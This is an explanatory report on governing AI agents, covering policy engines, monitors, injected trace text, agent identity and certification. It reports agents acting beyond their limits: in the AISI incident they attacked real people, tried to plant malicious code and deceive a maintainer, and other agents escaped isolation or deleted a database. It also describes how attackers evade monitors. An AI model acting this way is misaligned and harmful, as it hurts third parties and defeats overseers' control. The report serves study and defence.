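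These completion rates probably overstate how well ActGov performs. The AgentDyn rates are all multiples of one sixtieth, and the benchmark has 60 user tasks, so the final test apparently included tasks that GPT-5.5 had already drafted rules for. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, the agent completed only 10 percent of the ordinary tasks. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, it completed 22.4 percent. No attack succeeded in either case, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent could do so little.

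Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 ordinary runs, or 4.7 percent. They compared it with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. With its standard instructions, Auto Mode caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and had a false alarm rate of 9.7 percent. When it received Tether's rules as text, it caught 89.2 percent and had a false alarm rate of 3.5 percent.

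The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action. By the team's analysis, 28.2 percent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 percent of LinuxArena runs require a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted edit to a program is malicious. No formal monitor can make that judgement. The team also used benchmark runs to refine the rules until they stopped blocking too much, so new tasks would probably cause more false alarms. Even with a false-alarm rate of 4.7 percent, if one run in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 47 false alarms for each attack.

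### When the trace lacks the facts a rule needs

A rule about past events can be checked only if the trace records those events. Kekatos and colleagues tested how much this matters by running MonPoly on recordings from existing benchmarks. They did not run any agents, so their results show how often a rule would have fired, not how many attacks it would have stopped.

The first five rules were general, and each requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as a payment, a deletion or an export. At least one rule fired in 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. The rules also fired in 71.8 percent of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark of harmful sequences whose individual calls mostly look harmless. But they fired in 29.3 percent of ordinary AgentDojo runs (36 of 123), which is far too often for automatic blocking.

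The temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these results. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user sends only one message, at the start, and has no chance to approve anything later. The rule "No payment without approval" therefore flagged every payment, and a list of keywords would have flagged the same ones.

Kekatos and colleagues then used AgentDojo's banking tasks to measure how much each addition to the trace helped. Each row of the table adds to the information in the row above.

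| The trace also records | Rule this makes possible | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged | Flags that planted text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Flag every payment | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| Recipient | Flag payments to unknown accounts | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Source of the recipient's details | Same, but trust only accounts from a lookup that the agent made | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
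| Approvals | Require approval of this payment | Could not test | Could not test | Could not test |
| Times and changes of state | Require recent approval | Could not test | Could not test | Could not test |

Knowing the recipient lowered detection somewhat but cut false alarms from 44 to 24 percent of ordinary banking runs. There were only 25 of these runs, so the difference is five runs. Among 700 such runs from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not add any, because it fires only where the broader rule does.

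The last column shows a weakness of rules that rely on history. An attacker who can show the agent text may also be able to add it to the trace, and one planted line was often enough to make a stranger's account look familiar. White space databases had a similar problem when they accepted any location someone typed in. In these tests, the rule no longer had this weakness when it trusted only the results of lookups that the agent itself requested, though an attacker who controlled the tool that answers the lookup could still get through. The two versions of the rule gave identical results on the original recordings, so a test without this kind of attack would not have revealed the difference.

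τ-bench is a customer-service benchmark whose policy tells agents to ask before they change anything. Of its 1,980 recordings, 52.5 percent contain the user's permission before the change. Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record 12 fields for each event, including its time, any approval, and how much to trust the source, but more detailed recording would help only if users can respond.

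### Translating written rules into formal ones

Most organisations write their rules in ordinary language, and few have staff who write Datalog. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use language models to produce Cedar rules in four steps:

1. A program reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and lists the names and types that the rules may use.
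2. Gemini 3 Pro drafts rules from the written policy and the agent's instructions.
3. Cedar's own software checks the draft for syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions and rules that have no effect.
4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the draft with the written policy. Any criticism goes back to Gemini 3 Pro for another attempt.

Mondl and colleagues tested the method on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. Another team had written an 88-rule policy for it and converted 23 of the rules into code by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their method covers more of the policy, but their comparison gives no total. Their list of rules that fired during the test has 29 entries besides the default. Only 15 of these came from the written policy, and Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed the other 14 from the program code of a medical-records server.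 The list leaves out rules that never fired, so it does not show how many of the 88 the method covered.

In a replay of recorded runs, the Cedar rules blocked 352 of the 358 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. This is weak evidence that the translation was right, because a rule against all changes would have blocked all 358. Most of these runs were ordinary tasks, not attacks. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to get confirmation and to restate the patient's identity before a change. The recorded agents probably had no opportunity to get confirmation, just as in AgentDojo. In one set of ordinary tasks, the rules also blocked 94 runs that never tried to change anything, although Mondl and colleagues describe such runs as impossible to block. They did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under the rules.

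A draft can pass every automatic check of its form and still have the wrong meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured this for a related task, translating statements from ordinary language into Lean. The computer accepted 87.2 percent of one system's translations as well formed, but only 57.7 percent also kept the original meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found the same pattern in work on agents. None of the studies achieved an error rate in meaning below 10 percent for open-ended tasks.

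Some errors in translating written policies into machine-readable rules are easy to overlook. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses as a test case an error that turns permission for one item in a patient's record into permission for the whole record. The rule still links to the sentence it came from, which makes it look reliable. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports that models asked to translate institutional policies directly into rules blur the difference between what people must do, may do and must not do. They also invent names that match nothing in the organisation's data, so the resulting rules never apply.

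*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that when a sentence is ambiguous, two different formulas can both be faithful translations of it. In the example rule, "after reading confidential data" could mean at any time in the past or only during the current task, and comparing the formulas with the sentence cannot show which one the company meant.

FORGE's published rule shows how easily a translation can be too narrow. The English version forbids sending information to an external recipient if untrusted input has influenced the message and the message contains sensitive data. The formal version in the experiment applies only to the e-mail tool and checks only the "to" field. That was enough for the experiment, where the agent had no other way to send anything, but the rule would not cover a chat tool if a company added one. The condition about untrusted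 input would also be wrong for the example rule, because it would allow an agent to leak confidential data purely by mistake.

AWS already sells automatic translation of natural language into formal rules. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the resulting rules as correct in both syntax and meaning, but the research does not support that claim for translation in general. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text. Proofs like Tether's can show that the rules satisfy a shorter statement of what the company wants, but someone still has to write that statement correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it an open research problem to verify that a policy captures what people intended.

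Test cases are a more modest safeguard, similar to the simulator that showed people writing radio policies where a virtual radio would transmit. For the example rule, a manager could decide in advance whether the agent may confirm the lunch order after reading the salary file, and whether a second agent may e-mail a summary of that file. The manager can then compare these answers with the engine's without reading any Datalog. If they differ, the translation needs rechecking.

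## Identifying AI agents and enforcing rules when they act

A company can put a rule against sharing confidential data with outsiders in the agent's written instructions or in a policy engine that checks its tool calls. It can also have the operating system block the connection, or rely on the e-mail service to refuse the message. These options differ in who controls the check and whether it still works when the agent ignores the rule. An agent may ignore a rule by mistake, because it follows an outsider's hidden instructions, or because breaking the rule helps it finish the task.

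### Four places to check an action

| Place | Example | Who controls it | What happens if the agent ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | A text file of rules that the agent reads before it starts | Whoever writes the file, often the user | The action goes ahead |
| The software around the model | A policy engine that checks tool calls | The agent's developer or the company that runs it | The software refuses the call, but another route may avoid the engine |
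| The operating system and network | A sandbox, which limits the files and connections a program can reach | The computer's administrator | The system blocks the action, whichever program attempts it |
| The service the agent uses | A code repository that checks each user's rights | The service's owner | The service refuses the request, but cannot control what the agent does elsewhere |

Written instructions can cover things that formal rules can't, such as a request to be considerate towards volunteers. But they work only if the model they are meant to restrain follows them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and puts the checks outside the model.

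Every action that matters must pass through one of those checks before it takes effect, and the agent must be unable to alter the checks. They can sit in several places, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for outgoing network traffic, as long as every route passes through at least one.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once failed the first condition. Its list of commands that needed human approval included many that could send data to unknown computers, but mistakenly omitted one common network command. Instructions hidden in a code file could get the agent to leak a developer's secret keys with that command, even if the approval step worked perfectly for every command on the list.

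That case is one of 11 real attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses. In all of them, information flowed somewhere it should not have. The paper's summary lists excessive permissions in six of the attacks and a check that was missing or could be bypassed in only three. Its discussion of an attack on ChatGPT adds a seventh case of excessive permissions. The cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's argument, so these counts do not show how common each fault is.

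An operating system can block a network connection that a program opens on its own, which a policy engine for tool calls would miss. However, the operating system only controls access to files and connections, so if it lets an agent reach the mail server, it cannot distinguish an email containing a lunch order from one containing a salary list. The service receiving a request can refuse it even if the agent's owner has installed no controls.

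### What products relied on in 2026

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 production agent systems, 26 security plug-ins and 59 academic papers as of April 2026. It reports that 5 of 14 production policy layers relied on the model to obey written instructions. One example is the file in which Claude Code users write rules for a project.

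A policy layer is a single mechanism, and one product may have several. Claude Code also has a list of blocked commands that ordinary software enforces, and it can run inside a sandbox. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a third of products had nothing stronger than written instructions. It is also approximate, because the survey names only four of the five layers, and two of those four, including the coding agent Devin's planning instructions, are missing from its own list of the 14.

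The survey's more useful finding is probably that end users mostly write rules in ordinary language, while developers and administrators write settings or code. Other software can enforce the settings and code, but the product passes ordinary-language rules to the model as text. As a result, the people with the least technical skill usually get the weakest enforcement.

Most products also involve a person while the agent works. Fifteen of the 21 systems ask users to approve individual actions, and 16 let them set boundaries such as permitted folders. But one coding task can produce dozens of approval requests, and users who tire of them may click "always allow", so permissions tend to grow. Wang and colleagues found only two systems that let users narrow them again at all. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute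 to settings that gave the agent write access to live data during development work.

Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is indispensable, partly because none of the 21 systems they surveyed relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. But adoption is weak evidence that approvals work, because they also call current human participation "broken". The stronger argument is that a user's request often leaves out information that even a perfect model could not supply, such as which files the user considers private. The user can provide that information by setting one boundary at the start, without approving every step.

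### Connecting an agent to a responsible person

If an agent misuses a service, the service's owner needs to know whom to contact and which permission to cancel. But many people give an agent their own password, so the service's records show only the person's account and nobody can tell which actions were the agent's. The same problem arises when an agent runs on a laptop under its user's account. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it.

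OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, already supports much of this. Suppose an employee wants an agent to read a calendar:

1. The employee signs in to an authorization server and approves the agent's access to the calendar.
2. The server gives the agent a token, a piece of data that represents this permission and can include an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the token with each request.
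4. The calendar service checks the token and refuses requests that it does not cover.

The agent never receives the employee's password. But anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. NIST points to extensions that make the agent prove it also holds a secret cryptographic key, so a stolen token is useless on its own.

NIST's work is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, whether it should depend on particular hardware, and how an agent can prove that it has authority for a specific action. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In October NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management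 Systems* (2026), the second post in its series on the subject. NIST plans for the project to result in a non-binding practice guide with worked examples.

The government has the same problem with its own AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes intelligence official Doug Cossa as saying that agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

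The NIST project will start with agents inside companies and leave out "external agents from untrusted sources". That is sensible, because a company can issue the credentials, run the policy engine and control the computers. But shared infrastructure, such as a public website or a code repository maintained by a volunteer, mostly has to deal with strangers' agents, which NIST has left for later.

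Identifying agents also affects the people behind them. Flanagan (2026) raises this concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. If every request named the user, a maintainer could easily trace abuse, but every website would also learn who had sent the agent. One compromise would be a pseudonym that only the issuer can connect to a person. The website could block the pseudonym on its own but would need the issuer's help to pursue the person.

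### What counts as one agent

AI agents are harder to count than base stations, which are physical objects with serial numbers. One model can run as thousands of copies, some lasting only minutes, and several copies may share an account or a memory.

Enforcing limits and assigning liability both require knowing who operates an agent. If a website allows each agent ten requests a minute, an operator running 100 copies of an agent could send 1,000 unless the limit applies to the operator as a whole. If a copy causes damage, the victim needs a person or company to hold responsible, and the copy may no longer exist. To find the cause, an engineer needs to know which copy acted, which version of the model it ran and what instructions it had.

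Because no single identifier serves all these purposes, a credential could record the operator, the version and the running copy separately. A service could then cancel one copy's permission after an isolated fault, or block the whole version if every copy had the same defect.

### Passing permission from agent to agent

An agent may divide its work among other agents. If it gives each of them its own token, they all receive its full rights. A safer system lets an agent pass on only some of its permissions, for no longer than it holds them itself. Let $R_k$ be the set of actions open to agent $k$ in a chain, and $t_k$ the time when its permission expires. Each handover must then satisfy

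$$R_{k+1} \subseteq R_k \quad\text{and}\quad t_{k+1} \le t_k$$

For example, an employee might let an AI travel agent read a calendar and spend up to $500 before 6 p.m. The travel agent could then let another agent read the calendar until 3 p.m., but it could not authorize anyone to spend $600. *SpectraCert* proposed the same limit on delegation for radio certificates.

However, the rule does not limit totals. The travel agent could give three helpers $500 each, and every handover would satisfy the formula even though the helpers could spend $1,500 together. Someone has to keep a running total, as the SAS does for interference.

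Permissions can also combine in undesirable ways. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has collected from several sources, and whether the user may see the combined result. For instance, an agent with permission to read both staff rosters and sick-leave totals might combine them to work out who is ill.

Deciding how much permission an agent needs is also difficult. A base station's frequency and power needs are known before it requests a grant, but an agent told to "fix this fault" may turn out to need another file or tool halfway through the task. If the company grants every permission that might be useful, most will be unnecessary, but if it grants very few, the agent will keep interrupting people to ask for more.

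### Permissions that expire

Many agents use API keys, which are passwords for software and may work until someone cancels them. People often leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs. If a key leaks at a random point in its life, the thief can use it for half of that life on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

Short-lived permissions are also easier to revoke because the issuer can decline to renew them, as a SAS does when it refuses a heartbeat request. But without a further check, a token remains usable until it expires, so a service that handles payments may also need an up-to-date list of cancelled tokens.

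Aylward (2026) proposes a much more ambitious system of regular check-ins in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*. AIGA is an individual's proposal, submitted to the IETF as a working document called an Internet-Draft, and is not a standard. Its January 2026 version expired on 30 July.

Under AIGA, each agent would run on a "kernel", software that the agent could not change. The kernel would intercept important operations, such as running code or using the network, and report regularly to a regional authority. If the report was satisfactory, the authority would issue a "liveness token", a short-lived signed statement that the agent was still in an approved state. The rules would depend on how dangerous the agent was.

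| Risk tier | Examples in the draft | Time between check-ins | Permitted time without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Chatbots, filters | 24 hours | No limit |
| Low | Coding assistants | 1 hour | No limit |
| Medium | Trading bots, vehicles | 5 minutes | 1 hour, with stored approvals |
| High | Critical infrastructure | Continuous | 5 minutes, then only safe operations |
| Restricted | Weaponized systems | Real time | None |

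The two lowest tiers do not fail closed. A coding assistant could keep working indefinitely after losing contact with the authority, even if it could still reach the rest of the internet. A medium-risk agent could miss 12 check-ins before it had to stop, while CBRS stations near radar areas have only about five minutes before they must stop.

AIGA relies on other organisations to close this gap. Services would refuse agents whose liveness tokens had expired. The authority would publish a quarantine list every 15 minutes, and cloud companies and internet providers would block the agents on it. This would work only where those companies took part, and a quarantined agent could look for a provider that did not. Aylward expects operators to join for lower insurance premiums, legal protection and access to large customers, but offers no data on whether these benefits would exceed the costs.

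The draft also plans for someone hacking the authority. If the authority sent a strange but correctly signed command, such as an order to shut down a hospital's systems, agents in the two highest tiers could vote on whether to reject it. If more than 75 percent agreed, they would ignore the command, restrict themselves to safe operations and alert a human review board.

The agents' vote on a shutdown protects against a stolen signing key, but it could also block a legitimate one. The draft reports no trial that could show how often this would happen. The vote may also be less reliable than it looks, because 100 agents running the same model may share the same error and so would not provide 100 independent judgements.

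### Rules that websites publish for visitors

Websites already have a simple machine-readable policy for automated visitors. A site can publish a text file called robots.txt, which tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines or AI companies, which parts of the site to avoid. The following lines ask one crawler to stay out of a folder:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /drafts/
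```

A crawler's operator can easily write software that obeys this rule, but the file relies on the crawler to comply. If a crawler ignores the rule, the website will still deliver the page unless the owner has added a separate control.

The file identifies crawlers by the names they give themselves. These names are asserted facts, like the contact details in the white space records, so a crawler can use a different name or identify itself as an ordinary browser. The format also has no general way to state a purpose. An owner who welcomes search engines but objects to AI training has to know which crawlers serve each purpose and list them by name. The operator of an AI agent that opens one page for one user may also argue that the agent is not a crawler.

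Newer schemes use digital signatures to show who sent a request. The agent's operator publishes a public key at its own web address and signs each request with the matching secret key. The website receiving the request fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature covers the website's address and a short period of validity, someone who copies it cannot use it on another site or after it expires.

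A valid signature lets a website set limits for a particular operator and block that operator after abuse. It does not show which user sent the agent or whether the agent's purpose is acceptable. An agent without a signature can still imitate a human visitor, and a site that refused all unsigned requests would shut out people using ordinary browsers. Signatures therefore mainly help honest operators prove who they are. The problem is worse if users share their passwords with agents, since a company may then struggle to distinguish the agent from its customer, according to NIST.

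### The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, agents had access to far more than they were authorized to use. Their task was to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

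In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The table breaks down the figures in AISI's *Incident Report*.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
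|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43, or 21 percent, is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent. The conditions were also unusual, since the public versions of these models have their filters switched on.

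AISI's controls were missing or weak at most of the points where it could have enforced a limit. The instructions did not forbid this use of the internet. AISI did not monitor the runs in real time, so activity that began on 25 July continued until general security software detected unusual traffic on 28 July. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it, though none needed to because they already had an open connection to the internet.

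The human maintainer was the last check. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agent's actions violated its terms of service, but the terms did not stop the agent from attempting them. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Some runs also had a faulty task description, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the intended limits. This may have encouraged it to look outside them. Agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty description does not fully explain the behavior.

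In October, AISI (2026) reported that in simulated replays of the incident, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

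The replays were simulations, so they cannot establish what the model would do if it were certain that a person was real. An explicit order to leave a target alone might also have had more effect than information about the target. But the results are a good reason not to make the model's own judgement the only barrier, especially since its answer to a direct question did not reliably predict its actions.

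In other incidents, agents could also reach systems they had no authority to use. Anthropic reported tests in which it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes another case, in which agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The isolation in that case was in place but failed, so a sandbox also needs testing against an agent that tries to escape.

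AISI is now adding detailed network controls, which its other evaluations already had, to its cybersecurity tests. It is also adding monitors that can block an action as it happens, and will require a specific justification for internet access. A list of permitted websites may not be precise enough, because an agent might need to download tools from the same site on which it could contact strangers. The controls would have to allow downloads while blocking messages, code submissions and new accounts. Blocking new accounts is particularly important for revocation, since an agent that can open another account can carry on after the service closes the first.

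## Testing and certifying AI agents

A company that buys an AI agent, or lets one use its website, usually has to rely on somebody else's tests. These tests can cover the model's behaviour, the policy engine that limits it, or the organisation that runs it. For a rule against e-mailing confidential data to outsiders, testers can run the agent hundreds of times and count the leaks. Engineers can prove that the policy engine refuses every e-mail of a certain kind. Auditors can check that somebody is responsible for the rule and reads the logs.

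| Subject of the test | What a test can establish | How long the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | How often the agent breaks a rule in situations like those in the test | Until the model, its instructions or its tools change |
| The policy engine | Which actions the engine refuses, given correct facts | Until the rules, the engine or the software beneath it changes |
| The organisation | Whether staff had procedures and followed them | Until the next audit, if nothing important changes |

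Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, points out that an organisation can pass an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, or a similar framework while its agent has no effective controls. These frameworks cover how an organisation manages risk and who is accountable, but contain no rules that software could apply to a tool call. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, software can check before each order that the supplier is on an approved list, but people need to review periodically whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly.

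### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets legal requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The category generally includes agents that screen job applicants but not agents that write code for public software projects, even if they cause the maintainers a lot of trouble. Much of the harm that agents can do to shared infrastructure will therefore fall outside these assessments.

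The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. For seven of them, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to assess its own system, with no outside assessor. In the eighth, biometrics (such as face recognition), the provider may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied official European standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, an assessor designated by a national authority. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the procedure for that product.

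A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for products, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate. The provider can appeal. When providers assess themselves, there is no outside certificate to withdraw, so any penalty depends on the authorities discovering the fault.

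These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when its rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

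The same regulation introduced a list of codes for the technologies a notified body is competent to assess. "Agentic AI" is listed under emerging technologies and has a separate code from generative AI, so a body could be approved to assess chatbots but not agents. An agent built on a language model seems to fit both codes, and the list does not include a method for testing such an agent.

### American guidelines and private certificates

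NIST, the US federal standards institute, has no equivalent requirement. In its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The February announcement mentions no certificate and no penalty for companies that ignore the guidelines.

Private companies have moved faster. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, introduced the best-known agent certificate, AIUC-1, in 2025. Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate has more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and privacy.

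This account of the certification process comes from participants' own documents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributed to the standard, AIUC first helps the vendor fix any gaps. It then attacks the agent with hidden instructions and tries to provoke data leaks and unsafe tool calls. An audit of the evidence follows. BSI, an auditor, reviews the vendor's governance, policies and operational controls, according to its sales page, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's page, the whole process takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks. The certificate is valid for 12 months, but only if the technical tests take place at least every three months.

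Other private schemes certify organisations or products. Accredited bodies certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and a companion standard from 2025 covers follow-up audits and the withdrawal of certificates, according to the standards seller iTeh. AI CERTS's *UL 3115* reports that in November 2025 the product-safety company UL began offering a three-year certificate for AI products, with annual checks.

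| Scheme | Who tests | Against what | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed uses | The provider | Legal requirements | Possible penalties if authorities find the fault |
| EU AI Act, with a notified body | The notified body | Legal requirements | No certificate, or its suspension or withdrawal |
| NIST's initiative | Nobody | Voluntary guidelines | None |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC attacks the agent; an auditor reviews the evidence | AIUC's own standard | No certificate, and no insurance that depends on it |
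| ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited body | A management standard | No certificate, or its suspension or withdrawal |

AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor picks its auditor and decides which agent the certificate covers. Zeltser compares this arrangement with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

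AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That gives them a real incentive to prevent harm, but only harm that leads to a claim. AIUC would probably lose no money if a certified agent flooded a volunteer's code repository with useless reports, because the volunteer would be unlikely to file a claim.

Outside oversight of AI agents may increase. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' association, joined AIUC in launching a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used audit of technology companies' controls. Companies are also advertising the AIUC-1 certificate. In November the accounting-software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one (Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine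 Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). That month the head of Schellman, AIUC-1's first accredited auditor, published an opinion piece about independent assessments in a White House AI deal, under the line "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*).

Vendors tend to announce the number of tests without the results. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness". The company doesn't say how many tests the agents failed or how many failures AIUC would have allowed.

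### What a clean record rules out

Even if an agent passes every test, it may still break a rule occasionally. Suppose it does so with probability $p$ in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no violations in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest violation rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

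| Clean runs | Violation rate still possible | Violations this allows in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

Even if all 5,835 of ElevenLabs' tests were independent and found no violations, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.05 percent. The company says its platform powers over three million agents. If each held one conversation a day, that rate would mean about 1,500 violations daily. The average category had only about 417 tests, so the rate for a single type of failure could be as high as 0.7 percent. These are upper limits, and the true rates could be far lower.

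Repeating the same test adds less information than the formula suggests. If testers run 10 scenarios 30 times each, they have 300 runs but only 10 situations. Even if the agent never fails, it could still fail in up to 26 percent of the situations that the scenarios were meant to represent. (With so few, the exact calculation differs from the 3/n rule, which would give 30 percent.)

Sistla and colleagues red-teamed Tether, the policy engine for coding agents, by giving an attacking agent 10 tasks and up to 15 rounds at each. The final version stopped every attack, but the small number of trials leaves the true attack success rate uncertain. If all 150 possible rounds took place and were independent, a rate of up to 2 percent would still be plausible. If only the tasks count as independent, that limit rises to 26 percent.

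The calculation also assumes that the agent will meet the same kinds of situation in use as in the test. Results can differ greatly even between two tests of similar work. Claude Code's Auto Mode uses a language model to review commands. It wrongly blocked 35.3 percent of ordinary runs on one of Sistla and colleagues' benchmarks for coding agents, but only 5.7 percent on the other. A customer whose work resembled the first benchmark would have had far more runs wrongly blocked than a certificate based on the second would suggest.

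### When test results stop applying

**Variation between runs.** An agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. When Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced the customer-service benchmark τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25 percent. Newer models are more capable, but variation still matters when violations are rare. In the July 2026 incident at AISI, 34 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 had no unsanctioned actions, so a tester who looked at one run would probably have seen none. Models that act as monitors vary too. Sistla and colleagues found that Auto Mode could reach different verdicts on the same recorded run.

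Testers can deal with this by running each scenario many times. The other obstacles are harder to overcome because they make the tested agent different from the one in use.

A small update to an approved agent can improve one test result and worsen another. When Sistla and colleagues gave Auto Mode their own security rules as text, without changing the underlying model, its false-alarm rate on the first benchmark fell from 35.3 to 14.7 percent, but the share of attacks it caught also fell, from 86.9 to 82.4 percent. A vendor that checked only for false alarms would have considered the change an improvement. Replacing the model could change the agent's behaviour much more.

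The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count. If replacing the underlying model doesn't count either, a four-year certificate could remain valid through several model replacements, and the agent in use might be very different from the one that passed.

AIUC-1's quarterly tests better match the pace of updates. But if an update introduces a fault at a random time, the next test will be about 45 days away on average. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to find out exactly which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

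A laboratory can test a radio on every channel it may use, but an AI agent's owner can connect the agent to a new tool the day after it is tested. An agent with 20 tools can make five calls in $20^5$, or 3.2 million, different sequences, not counting the possible arguments. Adding one more tool creates about 884,000 untested sequences.

Tests of what a model writes also poorly predict what it does with tools. Koch cites research in which safe behaviour in text did not reliably carry over to tool calls, and a benchmark on which no agent scored above 60 percent for safety. Policy rules can also transfer badly, as ActGov's did between benchmarks.

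EU law will help providers of high-risk systems somewhat by requiring their tool suppliers to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access needed for compliance. But free, open-source tools are exempt, and agents use many of them.

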